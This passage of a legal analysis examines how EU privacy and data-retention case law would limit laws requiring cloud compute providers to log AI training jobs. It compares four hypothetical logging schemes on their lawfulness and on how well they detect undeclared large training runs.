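Calling the scheme a security measure would not take it outside EU law. *Privacy International* settled this for duties imposed on telecoms companies, and the GDPR leads to a similar result for cloud companies. In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), C-439/19, a case about drivers' penalty points, the Court read the GDPR's exclusion for national security as covering the security activities of state authorities, so it would not cover a cloud company that keeps logs because a ministry has ordered it to.

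If an intelligence service collected the information itself, without imposing any duty on a provider, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights would apply instead. Such direct collection is difficult for compute because the most useful records are in the provider's billing and scheduling systems.

According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, member states want to exempt all data retention for national security from EU law, possibly by amending the ePrivacy Directive and the data protection rules. Similar efforts were a major obstacle in negotiations on the ePrivacy Regulation, which the Commission has since withdrawn.

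The Court might still have jurisdiction even if an exemption applies. Several scholars argue that a surveillance scheme can restrict the free movement of services between member states, and that a state that restricts it must respect the Charter. Others disagree. The argument seems stronger for compute than for telephones, because a German logging duty could directly affect a Finnish company that rents chips to German customers.

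### The planned EU retention law

The European Commission has been considering a new retention law to replace the one the Court struck down in 2014. If the new law covered cloud companies, it could require compute providers to keep logs without mentioning AI. González Vidal and Mildebrath, in *Towards new EU data retention rules*, trace the plan to an expert group on police access to data, which the Commission set up in June 2023. The experts largely agreed that the EU needed common rules on retaining metadata, and wanted those rules to cover all present and future "data handlers".

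A compute provider would count as a data handler under almost any definition. The EDPB supported common rules in principle but objected to such a broad scope, warning that it could amount to blanket retention and mass surveillance. The ruling on hosting companies gives that objection a firm legal basis, because a general duty does not become more targeted when it is extended from telephone companies to cloud companies.

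Governments have also shown interest in a broad retention law. In September 2025 the Danish presidency asked member states whether providers covered by the e-Evidence Regulation, which include many online services besides telecoms, should have to retain data for investigating serious crime. According to a later presidency document quoted in heise online's *Data Retention*, most member states supported the "broadest possible scope" and wanted to be able to add services as technology changed. Most favoured a retention period of one year, with a minimum of six months. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* (2025) names cloud storage among the targets.

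The debate has been mainly about messaging services, and renting chips is different from storing files. But if the Commission could extend the list of services later, it might add compute providers without a new debate in Parliament about AI. For opponents of logging by cloud companies, the clause allowing such extensions matters more than the first list.

Microsoft asked the Commission for a narrower law, with a retention duty covering only basic subscriber information and traffic data that companies already hold, and only for serious crime. It also suggested that smaller companies and those that sell to other businesses might need exemptions where the duty would be disproportionate. As a large cloud company, Microsoft has a commercial interest in limiting the law, but an exemption for business services also makes legal sense because the customer is a company, and often only that company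 knows which people use the account.

Such an exemption would exclude most chip rental from the law. Governments could still ask a provider for existing records in a specific case, but they would need a separate compute law to make it collect new ones. Even supporters of monitoring may be better off with a separate law, because one written for police investigations would be designed for serious crime, while a compute regulator mainly wants to know which companies are training large models. The police law would also focus on who contacted whom and from where, and would probably leave out chip-hours.

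The Commission planned to finish its impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June, but that timetable has slipped. In July, González Vidal and Mildebrath wrote that the results were still unpublished and that a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. Berthélémy and Lund still referred to the Commission's "plans" on 20 November, and no proposal appears to have followed by early December.

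## Controlling government access and automated flagging

The Court of Justice treats access to stored data as a separate interference with privacy and data protection, so authorities may not read compute providers' records just because a law may require the providers to store them. The law must also set out who may see the records, for what purpose and by what procedure. Access also depends on lawful storage. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), C-746/18, the Court held that authorities may obtain traffic and location data only if the company retained them lawfully.

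Most of these rules come from telephone cases, so applying them to an AI regulator is an inference. The regulator could argue that its requests resemble the Latvian tax authority's request for car advertisements, for which the Court did not require a judge's approval. That argument is good when the regulator requests company totals and contact names, but weaker when it requests job logs, which have much more in common with telephone records than with published advertisements.

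### Approval before access

*Prokuratuur* is Estonian for the public prosecutor's office. According to the CJEU's press release, *Access, for purposes in the criminal field, to a set of traffic* (2021), an Estonian court sentenced a defendant, H. K., to two years in prison for theft, use of another person's bank card, and violence against people involved in court proceedings. Some of the evidence came from telephone records, which Estonian operators had to keep on everyone for a year. Investigators could seek these records for any offence if a prosecutor agreed.

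The CJEU held that only serious crime or a serious threat to public security justifies access to traffic and location data that allow precise conclusions about someone's private life. This applies even to requests for very little data or a very short period, which the Estonian judges had asked about, because nobody knows what the records reveal until they have read them. Whoever approves the request therefore has to judge it by the risk that this type of data generally carries. The authority must still limit each request to the data and the period it strictly needs.

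A court or an independent administrative body must approve an authority's request before the authority gets access, and the authority must give reasons for the request. In a justified emergency the review may come afterwards, but it must follow quickly. Outside emergencies, a later check by a judge is not enough, because the review is meant to prevent excessive access.

The Estonian prosecutor could not give this approval, because the prosecutor directed the investigation and might later argue the case at trial. This was so even though Estonian law required prosecutors to act independently and to look for evidence in the suspect's favour. Mildebrath and González Vidal note that in the Irish case of 2022 the Court also rejected approval by a police officer, even with help from a partly autonomous unit within the police. The European Court of Human Rights is more lenient and has accepted a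 French system in which a prosecutor approves access and a judge can review it later.

An AI regulator's investigators therefore could not approve their own requests for job logs, and a separate legal department inside the regulator would probably not be independent enough either. The Commission would face this problem if it received the power to demand logs, because it enforces the AI Act's rules on the largest models. A judge is the safest choice to approve requests. A data protection authority might also qualify, provided the law let it refuse requests and it took no part in the investigation.

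### The aim of the request

Suppose the regulator believes that a company trained a model above 10^25 FLOP in Frankfurt without notifying the Commission. The regulator asks the provider for six months of job logs for the company's 50 engineers. If the rule in *Prokuratuur* applies, a judge would probably have to refuse, because a missing notification is a regulatory breach and the logs reveal a good deal about the engineers. Even under the GDPR's longer list of aims, such an intrusive request would be hard to justify when the regulator could answer most of its questions from the company's chip-hours.

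A member state might try to solve this by making the failure to notify a serious crime. States have some freedom to do this because EU law has no uniform definition of serious crime. But as Mildebrath and González Vidal report, the Court does not let them distort the concept by including offences that are manifestly not serious. Hiding a model that the developer knows to be dangerous might qualify as a serious crime, but missing the two-week deadline would not.

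In a criminal investigation, the authorities may generally see only the data of people they suspect of involvement in a serious crime. In exceptional situations, such as a terrorist threat to vital security interests, they may also see another person's data if objective evidence suggests that it would help in the specific case. If a model were stolen, investigators could therefore ask for the records of the account that copied it, but not automatically for those of everyone who had access to the cluster.

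#### Passing the records on

The limit on the purposes for which data may be used still applies after an authority has lawfully obtained the data. In *Lietuvos Respublikos generalinė prokuratūra* (2023), C-162/22, Lithuania's Prosecutor General had dismissed a prosecutor for allegedly passing information to a suspect and the suspect's lawyer. The evidence was telephone data that operators had retained and supplied to fight serious crime. According to extracts in FRA's *CJEU Case C-162/22 / Judgment*, the Lithuanian judges pointed out that the Court of Justice had never ruled on this kind of later use.

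The Court ruled that the authorities could not use the data to investigate corruption-related misconduct in office. According to the CJEU's press release, *The Directive on privacy and electronic communications precludes the use, in connection* (2023), combating such misconduct is less important than combating serious crime.

If police obtained job logs while investigating a plot to design a pathogen, they probably could not give them to the AI regulator to help it fine a developer for a missing notification. A public university could not use them to discipline a researcher who had run private jobs on its account either. This may frustrate governments that already hold the evidence, but without the rule, an authority could get the data by citing terrorism and then use them for whatever else they showed.

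### Notice, security and deletion

Authorities that access people's data must tell them as soon as notice can no longer harm the investigation. Without it, an engineer would never know there was anything to challenge. In a Bulgarian case, *Spetsializirana prokuratura*, the Court required both notice and a legal remedy where a judge had authorised access without hearing the person concerned.

An AI regulator may know an engineer only by a login such as "team-07", so it would have to plan how to notify that person. Asking the employer to pass on the notice is simple but unwise while the employer is under investigation. The statute could instead require the provider to send the notice to the account on a date the approving judge sets.

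In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson*, the Court required that retained traffic and location data be protected by a particularly high level of security, stored within the EU, and irreversibly destroyed when the retention period ends. By analogy, a provider that must keep job logs should not store them on its parent company's servers in the United States. The regulator's copies also need a deletion date. The European Court of Human Rights requires clear time limits for destroying data that authorities have accessed in criminal proceedings, and a compute law could require the regulator to immediately delete any log that proves irrelevant.

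### When lighter review is enough

Prior approval is unnecessary when access is not a serious interference. In *La Quadrature du Net II*, the French copyright agency could obtain the name behind an IP address without asking a judge, as long as the name did not help it draw precise conclusions about the subscriber's private life.

However, the agency's procedure had several stages, and the agency learned more about a subscriber with each new request. The Court therefore required prior review, which software cannot carry out, at the stage where the combined information could become revealing.

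An AI regulator could gradually end up in the same situation. It might first ask who holds an account, then which user started a certain job, and finally what else that user ran. Each request looks modest, but together the answers would let the regulator reconstruct a person's work. The table shows how the rulings would probably apply.

| What the regulator requests | How serious is the interference? | Prior approval by a court or independent body? |
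|---|---|---|
| A company's monthly chip-hours | None, unless the customer is a sole trader | No, but the provider should be able to challenge the order in court |
| Name of an account holder or contact person | Usually not serious | No |
| Name of the user who started one job | Depends on what the regulator already knows about the job | Advisable; necessary if the answer would be revealing |
| Months of job and login records for named users | Serious | Yes, and probably only for serious crime or threats to security |

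Some national telecoms laws already grant access to data in tiers. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that Irish authorities can obtain basic user data for ordinary crime, IP addresses for serious crime, and other traffic and location data for state security. Poland has no serious crime threshold, though it has said it would consider reforms. A compute law could use the Irish structure and add company totals as the lowest tier.

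### The e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let judicial authorities in one member state send orders directly to service providers in another. Before that, they had to go through the authorities of the provider's country. Denmark does not take part.

The e-Evidence Regulation covers some cloud companies. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* lists online and cloud-based services that store or process data for users, though the regulation's definition requires storage to be a defining component of the service. A cloud company that rents out chips together with storage for training data and model files probably meets this condition, while a data centre that only leases floor space and electricity probably does not.

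There are two kinds of order. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, a guide by an Irish law firm, gives the deadlines:

- A production order requires the provider to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency.
- A preservation order requires the provider to keep data for up to 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30.

Production orders can cover subscriber data, IP addresses, traffic data and content, according to Bird & Bird's *e–Evidence Regulation*. Login times count as traffic data under the regulation, and job logs probably do too, while code and training data would be content. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out*, a prosecutor can demand subscriber data without prior review by an authority in the provider's country. For most traffic data and all content, a judge or court must issue or validate the order, and the offence must generally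 carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. These rules largely match the Court's distinction between identifying someone and examining what they did.

Under the regulation, an authority may order a provider acting as a processor to produce data that it handles for a customer only if the authority cannot identify the customer or if approaching the customer might harm the investigation. A provider that ignores an order risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The eight-hour clock starts today*.

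The regulation has two large gaps for compute monitoring. It applies only to criminal proceedings, so it could help police trace a stolen model but not help the Commission find a missing notification. It also covers only data that the provider has already stored when the order arrives, as Bird & Bird stress. An authority therefore cannot use it to make a provider start logging jobs or to watch a training run live. A regulator would need a separate power in a compute statute to do either.

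### Software that scans every customer

The safeguards above are designed for cases where an official asks for particular records. A provider could instead run software over all its customers' telemetry and report whatever looks like an undeclared training run. Fewer people would see the data, but the software would examine data from every customer.

The Court considered something similar in *La Quadrature du Net I*. French law allowed the authorities to have telecoms companies run software over their users' traffic data to look for signs of terrorism. The Court regarded this as general and indiscriminate processing, even though most users would never appear in the results. It accepted such scanning only under strict conditions:

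- The country faces the kind of threat to national security that would permit general retention, and the scanning lasts no longer than strictly necessary.
- A court or an independent body with binding powers can effectively review the decision to scan.
- The authorities set the criteria in advance and re-examine them regularly. The criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and may not rest solely on sensitive data such as religion or ethnic origin.
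- A person examines each match individually before anyone takes action against the user.
- The authorities publish general information about the scanning, and notify people whom they single out for closer analysis.

If the ruling extends to compute providers, a state could not order them to scan every user's job logs for missing notifications, because that is not a national security purpose. It could order them to scan company totals and cluster-wide readings, most of which are not personal data. The safeguards would still be sensible for these scans, since a start-up can lose its compute because of a false report.

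The conditions on criteria raise two problems for the existing proposals. First, a system that gave much weight to the location factors in Egan and Heim's "high-risk" profile could mostly flag people of certain nationalities, even if nationality was not a criterion. Second, the Court's ruling in the airline passenger case excludes self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review. A workload classifier that engineers train once, test and then leave unchanged might be acceptable, but someone would still have to be able to explain why it flagged a particular account.

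#### Two hundred false alarms for four real cases

Suppose a provider has 20,000 accounts, and four of them are secretly training models above the threshold. The software detects 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts. On average it produces

true alarms = 4 × 0.95 = 3.8

false alarms = 19,996 × 0.01 ≈ 200

share of alarms that are real = 3.8 ÷ (3.8 + 200) ≈ 1.9%

The software flags about 200 innocent accounts for every four guilty ones. An official who knows that it catches 95% of real cases may assume that a flagged account is 95% likely to be guilty, when the true figure is below 2%. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Mildebrath and González Vidal suggest that a future EU retention law could set standards for human review to guard against it.

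The result depends on how many accounts the software examines and how often it is wrong. In the last two rows, the provider first removes every account that has used too few chip-hours, which leaves an assumed 50 accounts, including all four real cases.

| Accounts scanned | False alarm rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 0.4% |
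| 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 1.9% |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 16% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 89% |
| 50 | 20% | 9 | 29% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it, because a large chatbot company's computing use looks more like a training run than a student's does. But excluding small accounts helps more than making the software ten times more precise, and it requires only billing data. The provider would first have to add up usage across related accounts to catch training runs split between them.

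Repeated scanning wrongly flags more customers. If the provider scans all 20,000 accounts every month and the errors are independent, about 11% of innocent customers, or nearly 2,300, will be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. If each check takes three hours, the 204 alarms in a single month would occupy four full-time staff, who would be under pressure to check less carefully. There would still be a 19% chance that the software had missed at least one of the four real cases.

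The share of false alarms in this example, 98%, is also higher than the share of wrong matches the Court tolerated in the airline passenger case.

#### When a score becomes a decision

Where the software affects individuals, Article 22 GDPR also gives them the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards.

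In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), C-634/21, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency and the bank could leave the applicant without protection by dividing the work between them.

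A compute provider could not avoid Article 22 merely by sending its flags to someone else. If a regulator nearly always suspends the sole traders whom the provider's software flags, the flag itself probably counts as the decision. To avoid this, the regulator's reviewer needs time, other evidence and the authority to disagree with the software. A statute could authorise automated suspensions under an exception in Article 22, but if the state ordered the scanning, *La Quadrature du Net I* would still require a person to examine each match before any suspension.

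Article 22 does not protect companies, which make up most large compute customers. The legislature should therefore give a flagged company its own right to see the reasons and reply before it loses access to its chips, except in emergencies.

### If the rules turn out to be unlawful

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in the Belgian retention case would rule out a transition period for an unlawful national monitoring law. Providers would have to stop collecting personal data under the law immediately, and the authorities would lose access to the data providers had stored.

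An EU regulation would stay in force until the Court of Justice declared it invalid. The Court can limit the temporal effects of such a ruling, but it did not do so in *Digital Rights Ireland*, so the Data Retention Directive was invalid from the day it entered into force.

In *Prokuratuur*, the CJEU left the admissibility of unlawfully obtained evidence mainly to national law, provided that the rules are no less favourable than those for similar domestic cases and do not make it practically impossible to exercise EU rights. A court may exclude the evidence, but it may instead give it less weight or take the breach into account when it sentences the defendant.

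A criminal court is required to disregard data that the authorities obtained through unlawful general retention or access only when the defendant cannot comment on the data effectively, the judges have no knowledge of the field, and the data are likely to have a decisive influence on the findings of fact. The output of a workload classifier could easily meet these conditions. Few judges know what network traffic between chips looks like during training, and a defendant cannot say much about a score if the provider keeps the classifier secret. A prosecutor would be safer with billing records, which both sides can check.

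Providers also risk a GDPR fine or an order to erase data if they keep collecting it after a court sets a monitoring law aside, because the legal obligation they relied on no longer exists. The Court held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), C-807/21, that authorities may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. A provider that followed the statute in good faith would therefore have a strong defence for logging before the ruling, but not for months of logging afterwards. The regulator may escape a fine, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether data protection authorities can fine public bodies.

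## Four logging schemes put to the test

A compute monitoring law has to meet all these requirements at once, so it helps to test complete schemes against them. The comparison uses a hypothetical European provider that rents out 50,000 H100 chips. It has 20,000 accounts and 60,000 named users, each with their own login. Forty of the accounts each use more than 7 million chip-hours a year, about what a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes at 40% utilisation. Each of those forty has about 50 users. For its own security, the provider keeps access and job logs on everyone for 90 days.

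Suppose the EU is considering four schemes:

- Scheme A: the provider identifies every customer and logs every job for five years.
- Scheme B: the provider identifies every customer but logs jobs only for accounts above the threshold, for twelve months.
- Scheme C: the provider identifies only its large customers and preserves existing logs when an authority orders it to.
- Scheme D: the provider reports each account's total chip-hours to a regulator every month under a code, and releases the name behind a code only after an independent body approves.

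A job log shows the user's name, the job's name, its start time, the number of chips and the login address. An EU regulation imposes each scheme as a legal duty, so none fails merely for lack of a statute. Each scheme's main purpose is to find training runs above 10^25 FLOP whose required notification to the Commission is missing. Schemes A, B and C are also meant to help investigate serious crimes, such as model theft.

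The verdicts are predictions. High confidence means that the Court of Justice would have to depart from its existing reasoning to decide otherwise. Moderate confidence means that the outcome depends mainly on one open question, and low confidence means that it depends on several.

### Scheme A: log everyone for five years

Scheme A collects personal data about all 60,000 users, and the number of people in the database grows as staff change jobs. Roughly,

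people in the database = current users × (1 + yearly turnover × years of storage)

If a fifth of the users leave each year and others replace them, the provider ends up with records on 60,000 × (1 + 0.2 × 5) = 120,000 people.

The regulation gives the provider a lawful basis only if the regulation is proportionate. Its main purpose does not justify logging accounts that use too little compute for a large training run, and about 58,000 of the 60,000 users (97%) belong to such accounts. Investigating crime is a better reason to log these users, since any of them might steal a model, but the same argument would justify keeping almost any record about anyone. The scheme therefore fails data minimisation.

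The scheme also conflicts with the CJEU's ruling on hosting companies, and a challenger would use the Charter to argue that the ruling's reasoning applies to an EU regulation. A serious threat to national security could justify general logging temporarily, but not a standing five-year duty. Strict rules on access to the logs would not make the scheme lawful.

Scheme A is almost certainly unlawful. A challenger would attack its logging of 58,000 people who have no connection to large training runs. To fix the scheme, the legislature would have to drop the general logging duty and limit identification to names and contact details, much as in the register of SIM card buyers that the Court accepted.

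Even the part that survives may achieve little. Heim and colleagues report that critics considered a similar American plan to identify all foreign cloud customers ineffective against cyber threats. They also warn that websites already claim to use AI to produce convincing photos of fake identity documents. A provider can check 40 large customers thoroughly, but it would probably have to rely on automated checks for 20,000.

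### Scheme B: log the largest accounts for a year

Scheme B logs about 2,000 people at any time, or 2,400 over a year with the same turnover. It also keeps their records for less time, so it holds about 2,000 person-years of job logs, compared with 300,000 under Scheme A.

The lawful basis again depends on proportionality. Job logs can show whether a large account ran one large job or many small ones, but the provider could tell that from the size and length of each job without recording who started it. Only the criminal investigations need names, so the scheme collects more personal data than its main purpose requires.

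The threshold can also trigger logging too late. A customer with 3,250 chips needs about 90 days to use 7 million chip-hours, so the provider would start logging just as the training run ended. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it has computed, to catch developers who train part of a model with each of several providers. This would also fix the delay, because an account with 800 chips can reach 7 million chip-hours in a year, and the provider could start logging as soon as an account rents that many. But the provider would then also log a company that rents 1,000 chips for a week and uses only 168,000 chip-hours.

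Under the retention rulings, the main question is whether the chip-hour threshold counts as targeting. The threshold excludes 97% of users, but it covers every engineer at a large customer for a year. A missing notification is also much less serious than the crimes for which the Court has allowed targeted retention. Access to a named engineer's logs would require a judge's approval and probably a serious crime.

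Scheme B is more likely unlawful than lawful, but confidence is low. The result depends on whether the Court accepts the threshold as a form of targeting, how important it considers the aim, and how revealing it finds job logs. A challenger would ask why the provider keeps engineers' names for a year when job sizes alone would reveal a large run.

The legislature could fix the scheme by separating its two purposes. The provider would keep job sizes without names for twelve months. It would keep named logs only for accounts that store a model with known dangerous capabilities, only to investigate serious crime, and for no more than six months, the period the Court accepted for all airline passengers. Unlike a large electricity bill, storing such a model would connect the logs to a specific risk of theft.

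### Scheme C: preserve logs on order

Scheme C requires personal data about the contacts at 40 customers, and about owners where company records don't make clear who controls the customer. It does not require the provider to log anyone's jobs in advance. An order to preserve one large account's logs would affect about 50 people. But the scheme depends on the provider's own security logs, which cover all 60,000 users.

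The regulation provides the lawful basis for identifying customers and obeying orders, while the lawful basis for the security logs is the provider's legitimate interests. A provider that kept those logs for a year instead of 90 days, just to be ready for orders, would no longer be keeping them for security. The law also has to state the purposes of preservation separately. The scheme satisfies data minimisation if each order names the accounts, dates and kinds of data it covers.

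A preservation order issued after a model is stolen fits the Court's conditions for expedited preservation. The GDPR's longer list of aims might also permit a regulator to freeze job logs because of a missing notification, but this is unclear.

Preserving the logs does not entitle an authority to read them. A regulator might argue that it can read them without a judge's permission because its request is like a competition authority's inspection of a company. Advocate General Medina considered such inspections in *Imagens Médicas* (joined cases C-258/23 to C-260/23). According to VBB's *Dawn raids* (2025), a law firm's note, Medina concluded that authorities can sometimes carry them out without a judge's prior permission, because the inspections concern businesses and affect individuals only incidentally, and because searching work e-mails is different from searching a personal phone that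 stores a vast amount of data in one place.

That reasoning supports a request for a customer's contract or monthly totals. It is less convincing for an engineer's job logs, because the regulator would be examining what the engineer did. The opinion also does not bind the Court, so the law should still require a judge's approval.

Scheme C is probably lawful (moderate confidence). Its weakest point is that it uses preservation orders for regulatory breaches. The legislature could reserve these orders for serious crime and require the provider to keep company totals for several years to find missing notifications.

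### Scheme D: report totals under codes

Scheme D requires no job logs. Most of the totals reported under it are for companies, but totals for sole traders and individual researchers are personal data, at least for the provider. The legislature could exclude nearly all of these people by limiting the report to accounts that use more than 1 million chip-hours a year.

That monthly report would also be short, with fewer than 200 lines. The provider can supply at most 438 million chip-hours a year, and the 40 largest accounts use at least 280 million of them. That leaves at most 158 million, so no more than 158 other accounts could exceed 1 million chip-hours.

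A legal obligation to report is the lawful basis for processing the few personal totals that remain. The data closely match the main purpose, and it is hard to see how the regulator could look for large training runs with less data. The retention rulings do not affect company totals, and the independent review is probably stricter than the access rules require.

The codes, however, would make it harder to check for missing notifications, because the regulator would have to ask for the names behind all 40 large accounts, including those of chatbot companies that have trained nothing. A customer would also have a different code at each provider, so the regulator could not add up that customer's usage.

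Scheme D is almost certainly lawful. A challenger would probably object to the remaining totals for sole traders, or argue on a company's behalf that monthly figures reveal trade secrets. The best fix is to report companies by name and registration number, leave out individuals, and let companies challenge the reporting duty in court. The independent review would then apply only when the regulator wants an individual's name.

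### Training runs the schemes would miss

A lawful scheme is of little use if it misses the runs it is meant to find. Developers could escape these schemes in three main ways.

Suppose a developer splits a run across eight accounts that each use 900,000 chip-hours. Schemes B and C miss all eight because none is large, and so does Scheme D if its reporting threshold is 1 million. Scheme A records the jobs, but someone would still have to notice that they belong together. Adding up the chip-hours of related accounts before checking their size would expose the simplest version of this splitting.

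Splitting a run between providers is harder to detect, though the largest models are difficult to hide this way. Heim and colleagues point out that a developer whose model needs ten times the 10^25 FLOP threshold would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. A developer whose run is just above the threshold needs only two.

**Late discovery.** Suppose a developer trains a model from January to March, and the regulator learns of it in May of the following year. The provider's own logs, which Scheme C relies on, expired by the end of June in the first year, and Scheme B's logs expired in March of the second. If the law requires Scheme D's totals to be kept that long, they still show how much compute the account used, but not who did the work.

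Only Scheme A still has the full logs, which is the best practical argument for it. The regulator could ask the developer for its own records, but Heim and colleagues note that developers acting unlawfully may not keep adequate ones. The retention rulings suggest that such cases do not justify storing 300,000 person-years of logs.

If a reseller rents 10 million chip-hours and passes 7 million on to a developer, the provider may see only the reseller under all four schemes. Scheme B could also log the employees of the reseller's small customers, because they share a large account. The law should therefore place the same duties on resellers as on providers.

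Schemes C and D work better together than separately. The company totals reveal a suspicious run. A preservation order then secures the detailed logs, if they still exist and there are signs of a serious crime.

The table compares the schemes before any repairs.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B | Scheme C | Scheme D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People whose jobs the provider must log | 60,000 | About 2,000 | None in advance; about 50 per order | None |
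| Finds a run split over eight accounts? | Only if someone connects the logs | No | No | Only if it reports small accounts and someone connects the codes |
| Has evidence more than a year after the run? | Yes, full logs | No | No | Yes, but only totals |
| Sees a reseller's customers? | Not reliably | Not reliably | No | No |
| Verdict | Almost certainly unlawful | More likely unlawful than lawful | Probably lawful | Almost certainly lawful |
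| Confidence | High | Low | Moderate | High |
| Weakest point | Logs 58,000 people in small accounts | Keeps names where job sizes would do | May freeze logs over a regulatory breach | Includes sole traders; may reveal trade secrets |
| Repair | Drop general logging; keep names and contact details | Keep job sizes without names; limit named logs to serious crime and six months | Limit orders to serious crime; add company totals | Name companies, leave out individuals and allow court challenges |

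### If the Court follows Advocate General Szpunar

Szpunar's opinion in the Belgian case would allow general retention under watertight separation, which would mainly help Scheme B. The judges would still have to extend his approach from telecoms companies to compute providers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he also limits it to the purposes in the ePrivacy Directive, so using the logs to check AI notifications would need a further extension under the GDPR.

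If the Court took both steps, the provider could store job sizes and times in one system and user names in another. Software could let an investigator look up who started a job, but not search for everything a person had run. This would resemble the one-way search for IP addresses in the Hadopi case. The provider would also have to remove job names, which can be revealing on their own, and ensure that nobody could reconstruct an engineer's working day from the job times.

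With these changes, Scheme B would more likely than not be lawful, though confidence would remain low. The regulation itself would have to specify the data fields and the twelve-month limit, because Szpunar criticised the Belgian law for leaving such choices to companies.

Separating the records would move Scheme A from almost certainly unlawful to probably unlawful. The logs would be less intrusive, but Szpunar still requires retention to be strictly necessary, so the provider would still have to explain why it needs five years of records about users of small accounts.

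The verdicts on Schemes C and D would not change, because neither requires general retention of job logs. They would also stand if the Court rejected Szpunar's approach, as Berthélémy and Lund urge.
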